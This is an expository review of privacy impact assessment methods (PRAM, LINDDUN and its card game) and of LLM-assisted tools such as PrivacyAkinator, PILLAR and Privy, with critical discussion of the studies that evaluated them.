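On the third worksheet, two participants scored the same loss of autonomy, caused by surveillance in the same product, at 7 and 26. They scored loss of dignity at 6 and 17. These seem to be impact totals, since 26 is too high for a single factor. If both analysts put the likelihood at 6, their risk scores for loss of autonomy would be 42 and 156, a difference large enough to change a decision. The analyst who gave the lower scores asked, "Does a regulatory fine matter more than losing customers' trust?" PRAM provides no way to answer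 that question. Participants who assessed Target calculated risks from 152 to 739 for different data actions and did not know which ones required action.

Two participants are too few to show how much PRAM scores usually vary, and Li and colleagues did not measure that variation. They also had beginners work alone, although NIST offers the method as a way to bring several departments together. A company with a privacy team would probably do better, but a startup that has just hired its first graduates might not.

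### Reviews of the evidence on PIAs

Researchers rarely watch people do a PIA. In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) searched four research databases for studies of PIAs in practice. They excluded purely theoretical work, including methods tried only on hypothetical examples. From 746 results and a check of the papers' references and citations, they found 45 studies, 30 of them primary research. Of those 30, 28 used qualitative methods, most often case studies, and only four included a survey.

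The quality was mixed. Many of the qualitative studies did not report how many people took part, how the researchers ran the interviews or how they analysed them. The surveys mostly sampled people who were easy to reach. Iwaya and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from case studies and expert opinion, which are weaker than controlled studies. Of the 45 publications, 38% are at least partly accounts of the authors' own experience. Some of these come from companies such as Nokia and Vodafone, whose staff have a reason to describe their PIAs favourably.

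Even so, the 45 studies contain many complaints. Some practitioners told researchers that finished PIAs go "on a shelf" and serve only as a metric. Other PIAs start so late that changing the design is expensive. Organisations often assess risks to themselves rather than to their customers, and PRAM's cost factors could encourage this. Consultants depend on the clients whose projects they criticise, and some clients press them to hide the main problems in the wording of the report. Nobody may check whether the team made the promised changes. Practitioners also said that ratings of likelihood and severity are vague and depend on who does them, so inexperience is not the only reason the two Zoom or Target analysts disagree.

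Studies reported that a PIA makes a team justify the data it collects, raises awareness among developers and catches problems while they are still cheap to fix. But Iwaya and colleagues found that the studies contradict each other on whether PIAs achieve their goals, and *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) still cites that finding.

*On the Evaluation of Privacy Impact Assessment and Privacy Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Wairimu, Iwaya and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers rarely evaluate how a method performs in practice, and that most methods have had only limited validation, usually a case study. Like the trials of the Catalan model, a case study cannot show whether the team would have found the same risks with a different form or with none. The paper covered methods from the scientific literature, and according to Iwaya and colleagues, organisations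 seldom use those methods. So the methods with the most published evidence are mostly not the ones companies rely on.

### How PrivacyAkinator works

Li and colleagues built PrivacyAkinator to address the difficulties their beginners had, then ran a controlled comparison, which is rare in this field. The tool replaces the blank table on PRAM's second worksheet with multiple-choice questions written by an LLM. It is named after Akinator, an online game that asks questions to guess which character a player is thinking of.

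The user starts with a short description, such as "an attendee attention tracking feature for a video conferencing app", and the LLM expands it into a list of functions that the user can edit. For this feature, it proposed detecting attention from the active window instead of the webcam, because a webcam would also capture faces and surroundings. That default is sensible, but it settles an important privacy choice before the user reaches the first question, and a beginner may not notice.

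The tool records the design as a picture with three layers. Li and colleagues first tried the kind of data flow diagram that PRAM uses, but it had no place for things like notices and user controls. Next they tried a storyboard, which showed too much at once. In the final version, the user sees the upper two layers as an overview and can open any part to see the third.

| Layer | Contents | Example for attention tracking |
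|---|---|---|
| Data flow | What the system does with data: collect, process, store or share it | Detect the active window, calculate a percentage, store it |
| Stakeholder interactions | How people are involved, for example through consent, notice, control or access | The host reads the report, and attendees may or may not get a notice |
| Design decisions | Individual choices, each with a name and a value | Storage period: 30 days |

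The tool needs a collection of design decisions to ask about. Li and colleagues built a first version by hand, identifying 96 different decisions in 40 real data practices. They then collected about 10,000 articles on privacy from TechCrunch, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *The Verge*, and used a classifier to pick out the 7,058 that were relevant to privacy design. An LLM extracted design decisions from these in repeated rounds until new rounds added little. The researchers assumed that important decisions are more likely to make the news because mistakes in them have serious consequences.

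Some decisions in the store apply in every field with the same options, such as whether consent is opt-in or opt-out. Others apply in every field but with different options, such as the type of data, which might be medical records in a hospital and GPS coordinates in a map app. A few apply to only one kind of product, such as whether a voice assistant disguises recorded voices.

When a user describes a product, the tool keeps only the news cases from similar fields. Each case has labels such as "health" or "financial". To measure similarity, the tool divides the number of labels the case and the product share by the number of different labels they have in total. If they share two labels out of four, the similarity is 0.5, and the tool keeps the case because the cut-off is 0.4.

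The tool then ranks the decisions that it could ask about with a score called mutual information:

MI(D₁, D₂) = log [ P(D₁ and D₂) × N / (P(D₁) × P(D₂)) ]

D₁ is a decision the user has already made, D₂ is a decision the tool might ask about, P is how often each occurs in the stored cases, and N is the number of cases. The score is high when two decisions appear together more often than they would by chance. The tool averages the score over all the decisions the user has made so far and writes questions for the three candidates with the highest averages.

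Suppose there are 1,000 similar cases, and P is calculated by counting them. The product gives each person a score in 100 cases, people can see the data about themselves in 50, and both are true in 20. By chance alone, we would expect 100 × 50 / 1,000 = 5 cases with both. The actual number is four times that, so the result is log 4, or about 1.4. Now suppose that 600 cases involve a choice about consent, and 60 of those also involve a personal score. We would expect exactly 60 by chance, so the result is log 1, or 0. After learning that Zoom scores attendees, the tool would therefore ask whether they can see their own scores before asking about consent, even though consent comes up far more often.

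This ranking finds product-specific questions that a general checklist would miss, but it can overrate coincidences. If two decisions each appear only once, in the same case, the result is log 1,000, or about 6.9, well above the other two. The tool needs another way to make sure it also asks about the basics.

"Exploratory" questions largely do that job. They have yes-or-no answers and add new parts to the picture. For example, the tool might ask whether the system shares the attention scores with anyone besides the host, and add sharing to the data flow if the user answers yes. The tool also checks whether whole categories, such as notice, are still missing. "Exploitative" questions use the ranked decisions and fill in details about a part that is already there, such as how long the system keeps the scores. The tool shifts towards these as the session goes on, or when a user skips an exploratory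 question. The LLM can also add follow-ups. For example, if a developer limits how much data outside companies can request, it may ask for the exact daily limit.

Users can choose several answers, write their own, skip a question or go back and change an answer. The tool asks at most 25 questions, and stops earlier if more seem unlikely to add anything. The user can then continue with more detail or move on to the assessment, where the LLM fills in PRAM's table of data actions and suggests issues for the user to accept or reject. For Zoom, its suggestions included that attendees may not expect this kind of tracking, and that the 30-second limit for deciding someone is inattentive is arbitrary.

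### The test on 30 known products

Li and colleagues first tested whether the tool asks about the right things. They chose 30 real data practices that had caused privacy problems, including Zoom's attention tracking, Facebook's sharing of data with Cambridge Analytica, Apple's AirTag and Tesla's car cameras. Eleven students with research training in privacy listed the design decisions they thought mattered most in each case, first alone and then in pairs. Two graduate researchers with more experience then sorted and ranked these decisions and kept the top ones as the reference list.

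The researchers then gave PrivacyAkinator a neutral description of each product and answered its questions based on how the real product worked. They used GPT-4o to compare the results with the reference list and corrected its judgements by hand. The tool covered 93.67% of the key decisions. In 77.33% of cases, it also captured the choice the company had made.

For comparison, the researchers simply asked three LLMs to write 20 questions about each product. GPT-4o covered 43.91% of the key decisions, Claude 3.7 covered 54.25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 55.22%. PrivacyAkinator itself runs on a version of Claude 3.7, so its lead of 39 percentage points over that model comes from the method built around it, not from a better LLM. The gap was especially wide for decisions about how people can exercise their rights over their data, where the tool covered 88.89% and the three LLMs covered between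 30% and 41%.

However, the comparison favours the tool in several ways. The tool could present up to 25 questions instead of 20 and adapt them to earlier answers. The baseline LLMs date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably write better questions without help.

A more serious problem is that most of the 30 products were already well known for their privacy problems. The tool's store of decisions comes from privacy news, and Li and colleagues do not report removing articles about the test products from it. They also used Zoom's attention tracking as an example while designing the three-layer picture, and they drew on one legal article about privacy incidents at Google and Facebook both for the cases behind the first version of the store and for the test products. The tool may therefore have been tested partly on material used to build it. The result is good evidence that the tool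 can reconstruct the issues in a known scandal, but weaker evidence that it can identify the issues in a product concept nobody has written about.

Several of the 30 products use AI, including face recognition on Facebook and a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, but none is a chatbot. The test therefore provides little evidence on questions that matter for LLM products, such as whether the company will train on users' conversations.

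### The test with 24 beginners

In the second test, Li and colleagues recruited 24 new participants, most of them aged 18 to 24 and with little knowledge of privacy. Each person assessed one product with PRAM's second worksheet and another with PrivacyAkinator, in random order and after a practice task with each tool. The four products were the same as in the earlier study. The researchers did not disclose to participants that they had made one of the tools. Two researchers then counted the design decisions in each finished worksheet and compared them with the reference list.

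| Average result | PRAM's second worksheet | PrivacyAkinator |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 35.8 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Design decisions described | 12.9 | 28.9 |
| Coverage of key decisions | 42.6% | 89.3% |
| Coverage for Zoom | 36.9% | 79.1% |
| Coverage for Alexa | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Coverage for Target | 38.2% | 93.9% |
| Coverage for 23andMe | 48.6% | 87.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, developers using the tool identified "47% more key decisions". The 47 is the difference in percentage points between 42.6% and 89.3%. In relative terms, they identified about 110% more, so the abstract understates the result. The "73% less time" in the same sentence is a relative reduction.

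Participants also found the tool less mentally demanding, giving it a median rating of 3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6 for the worksheet. Their results varied less from person to person too, which would help a company that wants comparable assessments from its teams.

Since each participant used both tools, differences in ability between people cannot explain a gap this large. But the two coverage numbers measure slightly different things. With the worksheet, participants got credit for a decision only if they thought of it themselves, whereas with PrivacyAkinator they got credit for answering a question the tool raised. The tool had already covered 93.67% of key decisions when the researchers answered its questions themselves, so the 89.3% coverage may mostly reflect beginners' ability to click through the questions. A participant who chose to keep everyone's attention scores forever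 would get the same credit for the storage decision as one who chose to delete them after the meeting.

The test did not measure whether participants understood the decisions better afterwards or would make better ones. If they answered all 25 questions in 9.7 minutes, they spent at most about 23 seconds on each, including reading it. One participant said that the tool made you "shut off the thinking part of your brain" and not look beyond its questions. Clarke had earlier raised this worry about checklists. However, a beginner who covers 43% of the key decisions by thinking hard is not obviously better off than one who covers 89% without much thought. A company could have people write down their own ideas first and then use the tool to find what they missed. Another participant suggested something similar for experienced developers.

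The reference list also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues organised the sessions that produced it, chose which decisions counted as key and then scored the worksheets. The two researchers who sorted the decisions agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, but this measures only how consistently they sorted them. Other experts, such as privacy officers, or the people who sat through tracked Zoom meetings might have chosen different decisions. Both the list and the tool also reflect what the British and American press finds newsworthy. The researchers warn that less-reported areas, such as connected medical devices and monitoring in factories, may get too little attention.

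A company that wants to use the tool for an unreleased product also has to send its plans to an LLM provider, unless it hosts a model itself. The Catalan regulator's offline program avoids this problem.

Both tests evaluated only the description of the design, not the issues that the LLM suggests. PrivacyAkinator leaves users to score likelihood and impact and to choose mitigations, so two beginners could use it to produce identical descriptions of the Zoom feature and still rate the loss of autonomy at 7 and 26.

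Li and Jin (2026), in *Turning Privacy Risk Assessment Into 20 Questions for Developers*, argue that much of privacy design is less open-ended than it seems, because the same decisions recur. The evidence supports this for describing a product but is less clear for judging one, since the same 30-day storage period might be reasonable for a doctor's appointment and excessive for a record of who looked away from a meeting. The USENIX slides for their talk list the remaining steps of PRAM, from analysing threats and harms to choosing mitigations, as "ongoing work".

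## LINDDUN threat cards and their language-model versions

PrivacyAkinator mainly helps beginners describe a product. LINDDUN focuses on the next step, working out what could go wrong. It is the best-known method of privacy threat modelling, which means systematically searching a design for ways it could harm people's privacy before anyone builds it. Mina Deng and colleagues published it in 2011, and researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium still develop it. The name comes from the initials of seven types of threat.

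Kim Wuyts, one of LINDDUN's designers, argues that organisations need both a DPIA and a threat model. A DPIA is a legal assessment of matters such as purposes and responsibilities, while a threat model examines the technical design (Wuyts, 2020, *LINDDUN privacy threat modeling*). In a PIA, the threat model would supply much of the list of risks.

### From a diagram to a countermeasure

The team starts by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows where personal data goes. It includes entities (people or outside organisations), processes that handle the data, data stores, and the flows between them. The team can also mark trust boundaries between areas that it trusts to different degrees. Flows that cross a boundary need the most attention.

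*A Taste of Privacy Threat Modeling* (Wuyts, 2023) uses the example of a talking doll, in effect a voice assistant for children. When a child asks a question, the doll sends the recording to a phone over Bluetooth, and an outside firm analyses the voice. The table applies the seven current LINDDUN threat types to a similar doll, using invented examples. The definitions follow *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* (Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues, 2025).

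| Threat type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions to learn more about a person or group | The company compares months of questions and works out that the parents are separating |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | A recording stored under a number includes the child's full name and school |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to prove that a person said or did something | A recording proves that a child told the doll a family secret |
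| Detecting | Deducing a person's involvement by observation | A stranger picks up the doll's Bluetooth signal and knows that a child lives there |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much personal data | The doll records all day, although it needs only the questions |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information or control | Parents cannot find or delete the recordings |
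| Non-compliance | Departing from laws, standards or good practice | The company keeps recordings with no legal basis |

Most companies readily think of only two privacy threats, data disclosure and non-compliance, according to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*. Similarly, practitioners interviewed by Lee and colleagues mostly thought of privacy as data security.

A mapping table shows which threat types can affect which parts of the diagram. For each possible combination, the team consults a threat tree, which divides the type into increasingly specific causes. NIST's *Question 2* applies the method to genomic data. In one step, a laboratory sends a person's sample to a technician. If the technician is known for work on a particular disease, the delivery could link the sample to that disease. This threat falls under the profiling branch of the linking tree. NIST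 dismisses the other threat types for stated reasons, such as the person's informed consent. A reviewer can challenge those reasons, which would be impossible if the team listed only the threats it found.

The team then rates each threat's likelihood and impact and looks for a countermeasure. In one of Wuyts's examples, a "forgot password" page confirms that it has sent an email, so anyone can enter another person's address and find out whether that person has an account. This detecting threat is rated "limited" in likelihood and "negligible" in impact, and the fix is to show the same message for every address. But the same flaw would be much more serious on a website for people with an addiction.

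### The card version

LINDDUN's threat trees end in about 100 specific threats, and using them well takes expertise. In 2020 its designers released LINDDUN GO, which cut the list to 35 cards by merging related threats and dropping less important ones. The current deck has 33, according to its publisher, Agile Stationery. Each card names a threat and its "hotspots", the places in a diagram where the threat can arise. It also gives questions for checking whether the threat applies, an example, and the consequences.

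Ideally, the players include developers, lawyers, security staff and people who know the product's field. One player draws a card and looks for the threat at each hotspot. The others then take turns adding threats of the same type until a full round adds no new ones. Then the next player draws. A session typically takes several hours, though Wuyts also suggests shorter versions, including one for a person working alone.

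Suppose the doll's makers draw card DD5, which covers sharing personal data with more services or outside parties than necessary. They see that recordings go to the voice analysis firm. A colleague who knows that software in the doll or phone can turn speech into text would realise that the recordings don't have to leave the home. Without that knowledge, an engineer might call the sharing necessary, because the doll has to convert speech into text before it can answer a question, and the team would put the card aside.

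The team writes down the threat that an outside firm receives recordings of identifiable children. Wuyts's countermeasures include converting speech to text locally, deleting each recording afterward, and not linking questions to user profiles. The company still receives the text of the questions, so if a child tells the doll that her father drinks, the company receives that too. The team should record this as a residual risk.

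### Three beginners and a car charger

Langthaler and colleagues tested the cards on a planned electric-car charging system for a local energy community, an association whose members trade electricity with each other. None of the three team members had used LINDDUN before, but one knew about privacy-enhancing technologies. They compared two designs. In one, the community forecasts its own electricity use. In the other, it sends members' detailed meter readings, which can reveal a household's habits, to an outside forecasting company. The team deliberately made the second design worse for privacy to see whether the cards would reveal it.

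The same 19 cards applied to both designs, and one more was unclear. The results differed only in which threats the team judged to be a problem. It had assumed from the start that the community could be trusted with detailed readings and the outside company could not, so it treated linking and identifying threats as problems only in the second design. Langthaler and colleagues count this as a success for the method, but the result depended largely on the team's own assumption, and the team already knew where it had planted the flaw.

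The unplanned findings are better evidence that the cards help. The team had concentrated on technology, and the unawareness cards drew its attention to the households. The design did not tell them how the system used their data, and it did not let them choose how detailed the readings should be or correct or delete stored data. The examples on the cards also helped the team rule out a threat that it might otherwise have reported by mistake.

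The team had the same difficulty with card DD5 as the doll's makers might have. It decided that sharing the readings was necessary because the forecaster needed data, but concluded from another card that totals for a group of households would be enough.

The cards worked less well on details that the team had not designed yet. The detecting cards cover things like error messages, so the team could not assess that type of threat at all. Anyone assessing a product concept would have the same problem. The non-compliance cards were too general to help much. Finding countermeasures required knowledge that the cards do not provide, and people in Wuyts's early trials had also asked for suggested solutions.

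Like most research on PIA methods, this is a single case study with no comparison group. A 2014 evaluation of the full LINDDUN method compared participants' results with a reference solution in three user studies. According to Langthaler and colleagues, it found that participants identified threats correctly enough but missed too many.

### How PILLAR automates the method

A small company may not have a lawyer and a security expert who can spend an afternoon working through the cards. *PILLAR* (Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise, 2024) presents a tool in which LLMs do much of the work. The user fills in a form about the application, the data it collects and its data policies. They can also draw a data flow diagram, or have an LLM generate one from the text or a picture.

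PILLAR then offers three ways to find threats:

- In the simple version, one LLM reads the description and lists threats of each type. Mollaeefar and colleagues describe the results as generally unspecific.
- In the GO version, an LLM goes through as many cards as the user chooses, decides whether each threat is present and gives a reason.
- In the PRO version, the user picks one flow in the diagram and one or more threat types. The LLM looks for a threat at the flow's source, at its destination and along the way, and names the branch of the threat tree it used.

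The GO version can also simulate a team. Several LLM agents, each instructed to take the view of a particular expert, such as a developer or privacy specialist, assess the same card. Each agent then reads all the answers and reconsiders its own. After a set number of rounds, another LLM gives the final verdict.

The user decides which threats to keep, and an LLM drafts an impact assessment for each, which the user can edit. To suggest countermeasures, the LLM first reads short summaries of privacy patterns, which are reusable solutions to common privacy problems. It then reads the full text of the promising patterns, selects among them and explains how to apply them to the product. PILLAR exports everything as a PDF report.

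This gives the user the suggested solutions that the card game lacks. But PILLAR depends heavily on the initial description. If the doll's makers forget to mention the voice analysis firm, using five agents instead of one won't fix the omission. PrivacyAkinator prompts users for missing details, so a team could use it first and give its output to PILLAR. According to its introduction, the 2024 paper includes case studies and evaluation results, but it contains neither.

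### Whether several agents beat one

*Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) compares single LLMs with groups of agents on LINDDUN GO, using both commercial cloud models and models that a company can run on its own computers.

The published code, stfbk's *PILLAR Go Evaluation Framework*, runs the test on three invented or real applications, each with a description, a list of its data and a reference answer for every card. It compares the model's yes-or-no answers with the reference answers and calculates several scores, including precision (the share of reported threats that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference threats that the model reported). If 12 of the 33 cards apply to an application and a model marks 16 as threats, 10 of them correctly, its precision is 10/16, or 63%, and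 its recall is 10/12, or 83%. A model that marked every card as a threat would have perfect recall but a precision of only 36%. GPT-4o and a Gemini model separately grade the models' reasons. A further experiment varies the number of discussion rounds from one to three.

Bissoli and colleagues conclude that groups of agents can be more accurate and complete than a single LLM, but they don't claim that this is usually so. They also found that local models, which let a company keep its unreleased plans in-house, can perform comparably to cloud models.

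The test covers only three applications and 33 cards, so each run produces 99 verdicts, and a difference of five percentage points in accuracy comes from about five of them. The code's documentation describes the reference answers as "generated or curated". If an LLM wrote some of them, a high score partly measures agreement between models. Yes-or-no verdicts also leave out much of what a team needs to know. In the car-charging study, the safer and riskier designs received identical verdicts.

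Comparisons with people are less encouraging. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested six LLM tools on two applications with biometric authentication. It compared the 56 threat models they produced with four reference sets representing the work of novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on expert-level threats. The choice of LLM affected the results about as much as the way the tools prompted it. Newer models would therefore probably do better, but an old tool might need better prompts to get the full benefit.

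### What the list misses in AI products

A fixed list is good for reminding people of threats that recur across products, as the unawareness cards did in the energy project. It also covers some of the threats that AI adds. Wuyts includes inference under linking, so the profiling card should prompt the doll's makers to ask whether they will use children's voices to guess at speech disorders. But the original diagram shows only the planned uses, so it would miss a later decision to make those guesses from stored recordings.

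Like the AI privacy taxonomy, LINDDUN handles false statements about people poorly, because none of its seven threat types covers them. If the doll's weekly summary for parents included a false claim that their daughter was afraid of her teacher, the closest card would be the one on people's ability to correct or erase their data. The team might then add a "correct this" button, but that would help only if the parents realised the summary was wrong.

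The team may also fail to ask what a model trained on the doll's recordings has memorised, because the diagram would normally show the model as a process, not a data store. *PriMod4AI* (2026) argues that LINDDUN does not address privacy risks that emerge during a model's training, deployment or use. PILLAR has the same gap because it keeps to LINDDUN's categories.

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) changes three of LINDDUN's seven threat types and adds 100 examples for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Its developers worked from a chatbot and then tried the result on an AI agent. The other four types needed no change, which suggests that the old categories hold up fairly well and that teams mostly lacked AI examples. The new examples could help a lot, since the beginners in the energy project relied heavily on examples.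 But work on one chatbot and one agent cannot show whether teams would find more threats with the new version.

Teams can also use PLOT4AI, a separate set of 86 threats for AI systems, presented as cards. *PriMod4AI* criticises it for not connecting the threats systematically to the parts of a system. A team might therefore recognise that its model could leak training data but not work out which recordings the model was trained on.

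*The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) notes that LINDDUN, PLOT4AI and similar methods all focus on finding problems rather than choosing solutions. PILLAR's suggested privacy patterns are meant to help with that choice, but the 2026 benchmark scored only the verdicts on threats and the reasons for them.

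## How Privy leads a product team from an idea to an assessment

LINDDUN starts from a diagram of how data moves through a system, which a team with only an idea may not be able to draw. Privy, a tool that Lee and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, starts from a few sentences about an AI product concept. It guides practitioners to a short PIA with mitigations, using the AI privacy taxonomy as its list of risks. Its designers built on two earlier LLM tools, AHA! and Farsight, which suggest harms of all kinds.

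### Two tools that suggest harms

With *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), a team first describes a planned AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. An LLM then lists the people and groups the system could affect, including applicants' families. The tool makes a grid with these groups as rows and the ways the AI could go wrong, such as rejecting someone qualified, as columns. For each cell, it writes the start of a short story that casts the reader as, for example, an applicant the system has wrongly rejected. The story breaks off partway through a sentence about why the reader may be harmed, and crowd workers and an LLM finish it.

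In the test, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 wrote 4,113 endings for five systems. The researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless, though an ending counted as meaningful if it made sense and described any harm, however minor. The crowd workers and GPT-3 described partly different harms. For a system that scans employees' messages for toxic language, the crowd workers and GPT-3 each described about 14 kinds of harm per affected group, and together they described about 19.

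Nine responsible AI specialists reviewed the results. They found harms they believed they would have missed, but disagreed about whether a team should use AHA! at the start or only to check its own list of harms. They also warned that the tool may replace thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. The test produced more than 800 endings per system on average, so the reviewing work is a serious problem.

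Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) adds a warning symbol to the web pages where people write prompts for LLM applications. The symbol shows how many news reports about AI failures, from a collection of over 3,000, resemble the user's prompt. Clicking it opens the headlines, and another click opens a tree of possible harms. To build the tree, the LLM summarizes the prompt, suggests uses for the application, lists the people each use affects, and suggests harms to each of them. Users can edit or delete any branch, have the LLM regenerate it, and rate how severe each harm is.

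Such reminders seem necessary, because when Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing them. They then tested Farsight with 42 other employees. Participants listed the harms of an email summarizer, used a tool to assess a different application, and then listed the harms of an article summarizer without help. On average, the group that had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms the second time, and a group that had used a lighter version without the tree listed 3.0 more.

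Seven researchers rated the extra harms as no more likely or severe on average, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). The study therefore shows that people learned to think of more harms, but it can't show whether they learned to pick out the important ones.

*RiskLens* (2026) contrasts tools like AHA!, which make imagined harms concrete, with tools like Farsight, which also connect users to documented incidents. Privy does some of both, since an LLM can write examples for the product and each type of risk comes with links to real cases. Neither AHA! nor Farsight helps with mitigation.

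### What eleven practitioners wanted

Privy's prototype covered uses, affected people and harms in the same order as Farsight, but limited the harms to the taxonomy's twelve types. It also produced a one-page summary with similar real incidents. The designers tried it in hour-long sessions with 11 practitioners from eight companies, who each used it to look for risks in a consumer AI product they had worked on. Their reactions led to five design goals.

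| What practitioners said | Design goal |
|---|---|
| One had not considered how much sensitive data a customer-facing AI agent would need | Help users work out what the AI can do and what it requires |
| The prototype listed too many risks, and one person wanted help deciding which to handle first | Help users identify and prioritize risks |
| One wanted suggestions for what to do next | Help users think of mitigations |
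| One person's team had lost two weeks because it left privacy until the end | Produce a report that a team can share and discuss |
| Some rewrote the LLM's text, and one found it less imaginative than a professional | Keep users in control |

The study was a good source of ideas, but it can't show that these are the right goals. The researchers recruited people they knew or could reach through their contacts. Two of the 11 participants were privacy engineers, and nine had already taken part in discussions about users' privacy, whereas Privy is meant for people without privacy expertise.

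Privy has two versions. Privy-Template is a Google Docs worksheet, and Privy-LLM is a website where users can ask GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for suggestions. Both take the user through the same steps, so comparing them can show what the LLM adds, although a website and a document also differ in other ways. The designers say Privy-LLM could run on other LLMs, and a newer one would probably make better suggestions.

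### Describing the product and its uses

A team planning an AI meeting assistant would first describe the product's purpose and the data it uses. In the description that Privy's designers wrote for their trial, the assistant works in the background during an online meeting, then sends users a summary with highlights and follow-up items. It needs the video and audio from their cameras and microphones.

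The LLM makes no suggestions at this step, although its later suggestions all depend on what the team writes here. The description leaves out how long the company will keep the recordings and whether it will train models on them. PrivacyAkinator would probably ask about both. With Privy, the team has to notice the gaps itself, perhaps when it reaches the risks.

The team then lists ways people could use the assistant, including unintended ones. It names who would benefit from each intended use and who would exploit the product in each misuse. The first entry below follows an example in *Privy*, and the others are invented.

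| Use | Type | Beneficiary or exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| An attendee gets a list of tasks after a weekly team meeting | Intended, low stakes | Meeting participants |
| A hospital team checks which doctor agreed to call which patient | Intended, high stakes | Staff and patients |
| An employee who skipped a meeting reads the summary to find out who argued | Unintended, low stakes | The curious employee |
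| A manager uses the assistant's records to rate how engaged each employee is | Unintended, high stakes | The manager |

Privy-LLM first suggests four uses, one of each type in the table, and offers more on request. These types improve on Farsight's categories of intended, high-stakes and misuse, which overlap. For instance, the hospital's use is both intended and high-stakes.

Privy-Template has space for four uses, and the practitioner marks each one as intended or unintended. It doesn't mention stakes, so a team could list only everyday uses and never consider a high-stakes one, such as one in a hospital. But the labels at least make misuse harder to ignore. One of the 11 practitioners admitted they didn't like to assume that users would do "something pretty bad".

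### From uses to capabilities and data

Next, the team writes down what the AI must be able to do and what it needs to do so. In *Privy*'s example, the assistant can "recognize key action items", which requires access to device microphones and calendar data. The product description did not mention calendars. A calendar can reveal a medical appointment or an interview with a competitor, so this step uncovered a data source that a PIA should cover.

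In Privy-LLM, the LLM identifies the AI capability behind each use, using a published list of capabilities. It then infers what data the product would have to collect, how it would process the data, who would receive the results, and what infrastructure it would need. A second LLM merges everything into one summary, which the team can edit. Teams using the worksheet do this analysis themselves.

For the manager's misuse, the LLM might write that the assistant can compare how often and how confidently each employee speaks. It might add that this requires recordings linked to names, analysis across many meetings, and a way to show the results to the manager. The team never planned such a feature, but the entry shows which data would make it possible. The team could then decide to delete speakers' names once the assistant has sent the summary.

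The LLM's inferences can also be wrong. If it adds calendar access that the team never intended, and nobody deletes it, the PIA will describe a product the team isn't planning to build. The mistake would also affect the next step, in which the LLM uses the list of capabilities and requirements to suggest risks.

### Choosing, rating and ranking risks

Both versions define the twelve risk types and link to real incidents. For each risk it selects, the team describes how the product could cause it and whom it would affect. The team then rates the risk's relevance and severity as high, medium or low, and ranks the risks in the order it should address them, on a worksheet with room for three.

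| Rank | Risk type | How it could happen | Who is affected | Relevance | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surveillance | Managers use recordings to rate how engaged people are | Employees | High | High |
| 2 | Distortion | The summary says that the wrong person promised to finish a project | The person named | High | Medium |
| 3 | Exclusion | The assistant runs in the background and a guest from another company never learns of it | Outside guests | Medium | Medium |

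The second entry fits the wording of Privy's definition, although it is an honest mistake and most examples in the taxonomy's distortion category are deliberate fakes.

Privy uses a relevance rating where most PIAs use likelihood. This makes sense for a product concept, because nobody can yet observe how often something goes wrong. But a highly relevant risk can still be very rare, and the report would not show that. Privy also has no formula for combining its two ratings, so the team ranks the risks itself, which avoids PRAM's doubtful arithmetic.

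Privy-LLM can suggest one example of each of the twelve risk types. For an AI tutor that works from textbooks, it suggested a surveillance risk, "monitoring individuals' learning histories and performance", and named the students on the platform as the people affected. The designers prepared 23 example products, drawing on real ones from a public database of AI incidents, to show the LLM what a good answer looks like.

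Asking for one example of every type keeps the LLM from describing the same data leak twelve times. But the team gets a full set whether the product is a meeting assistant or a spelling checker, so the number of suggestions doesn't indicate how risky the product is. The LLM would also suggest only one kind of surveillance for a meeting assistant, even though the product could involve several.

The wording of each risk matters too. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes another tool, which instructs GPT-4.1 to explain how a risk would occur. The instructions give "Creates bias in the system" as a bad example and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. For the meeting assistant, "surveillance of employees" would be a poor entry because the team could not tell from it which feature to change.

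### Why users rate every suggestion

Users must rate a suggested risk's relevance and severity before it can go into the assessment. The designers call this "design friction", a deliberate obstacle that makes people stop and think. Twelve suggestions are far fewer than AHA!'s hundreds, but a hurried team could still accept them all if that took one click. The ratings require someone to decide whether each risk applies to the product.

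The ratings may not be very accurate. The researchers who rated Farsight's harms knew the field and still barely agreed, so two product teams may well disagree about whether a guest never learning of the assistant is a medium or a high risk. The main benefit of asking for ratings is that people have to read the suggestion, but even that is uncertain, because a user can choose "high" twice without thinking. As with PrivacyAkinator, it would be safer to have users list their own ideas first.

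### Questions about mitigations

The team then writes a mitigation plan, working on one risk at a time. The plan carries over to the next risk, since one change may help with several. For example, a visible notice that the assistant is running would inform the outside guest and might also discourage managers from using the assistant to watch people. For each risk, the team rates how confident it is that the plan will work. It does not rate the risk again, so a Privy assessment does not state a residual risk.

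At this step, both versions give the user questions. They come from a framework that Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), in *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*, drew up to explain why people ignore expert advice about protecting themselves. For example, fewer than 10% of Google account holders had turned on two-factor authentication by early 2018. Das and colleagues identified three barriers:

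- **Awareness:** people may not know about a threat or the defences against it.
- **Motivation:** they may know but not want to act, because it takes too much effort or makes them look paranoid.
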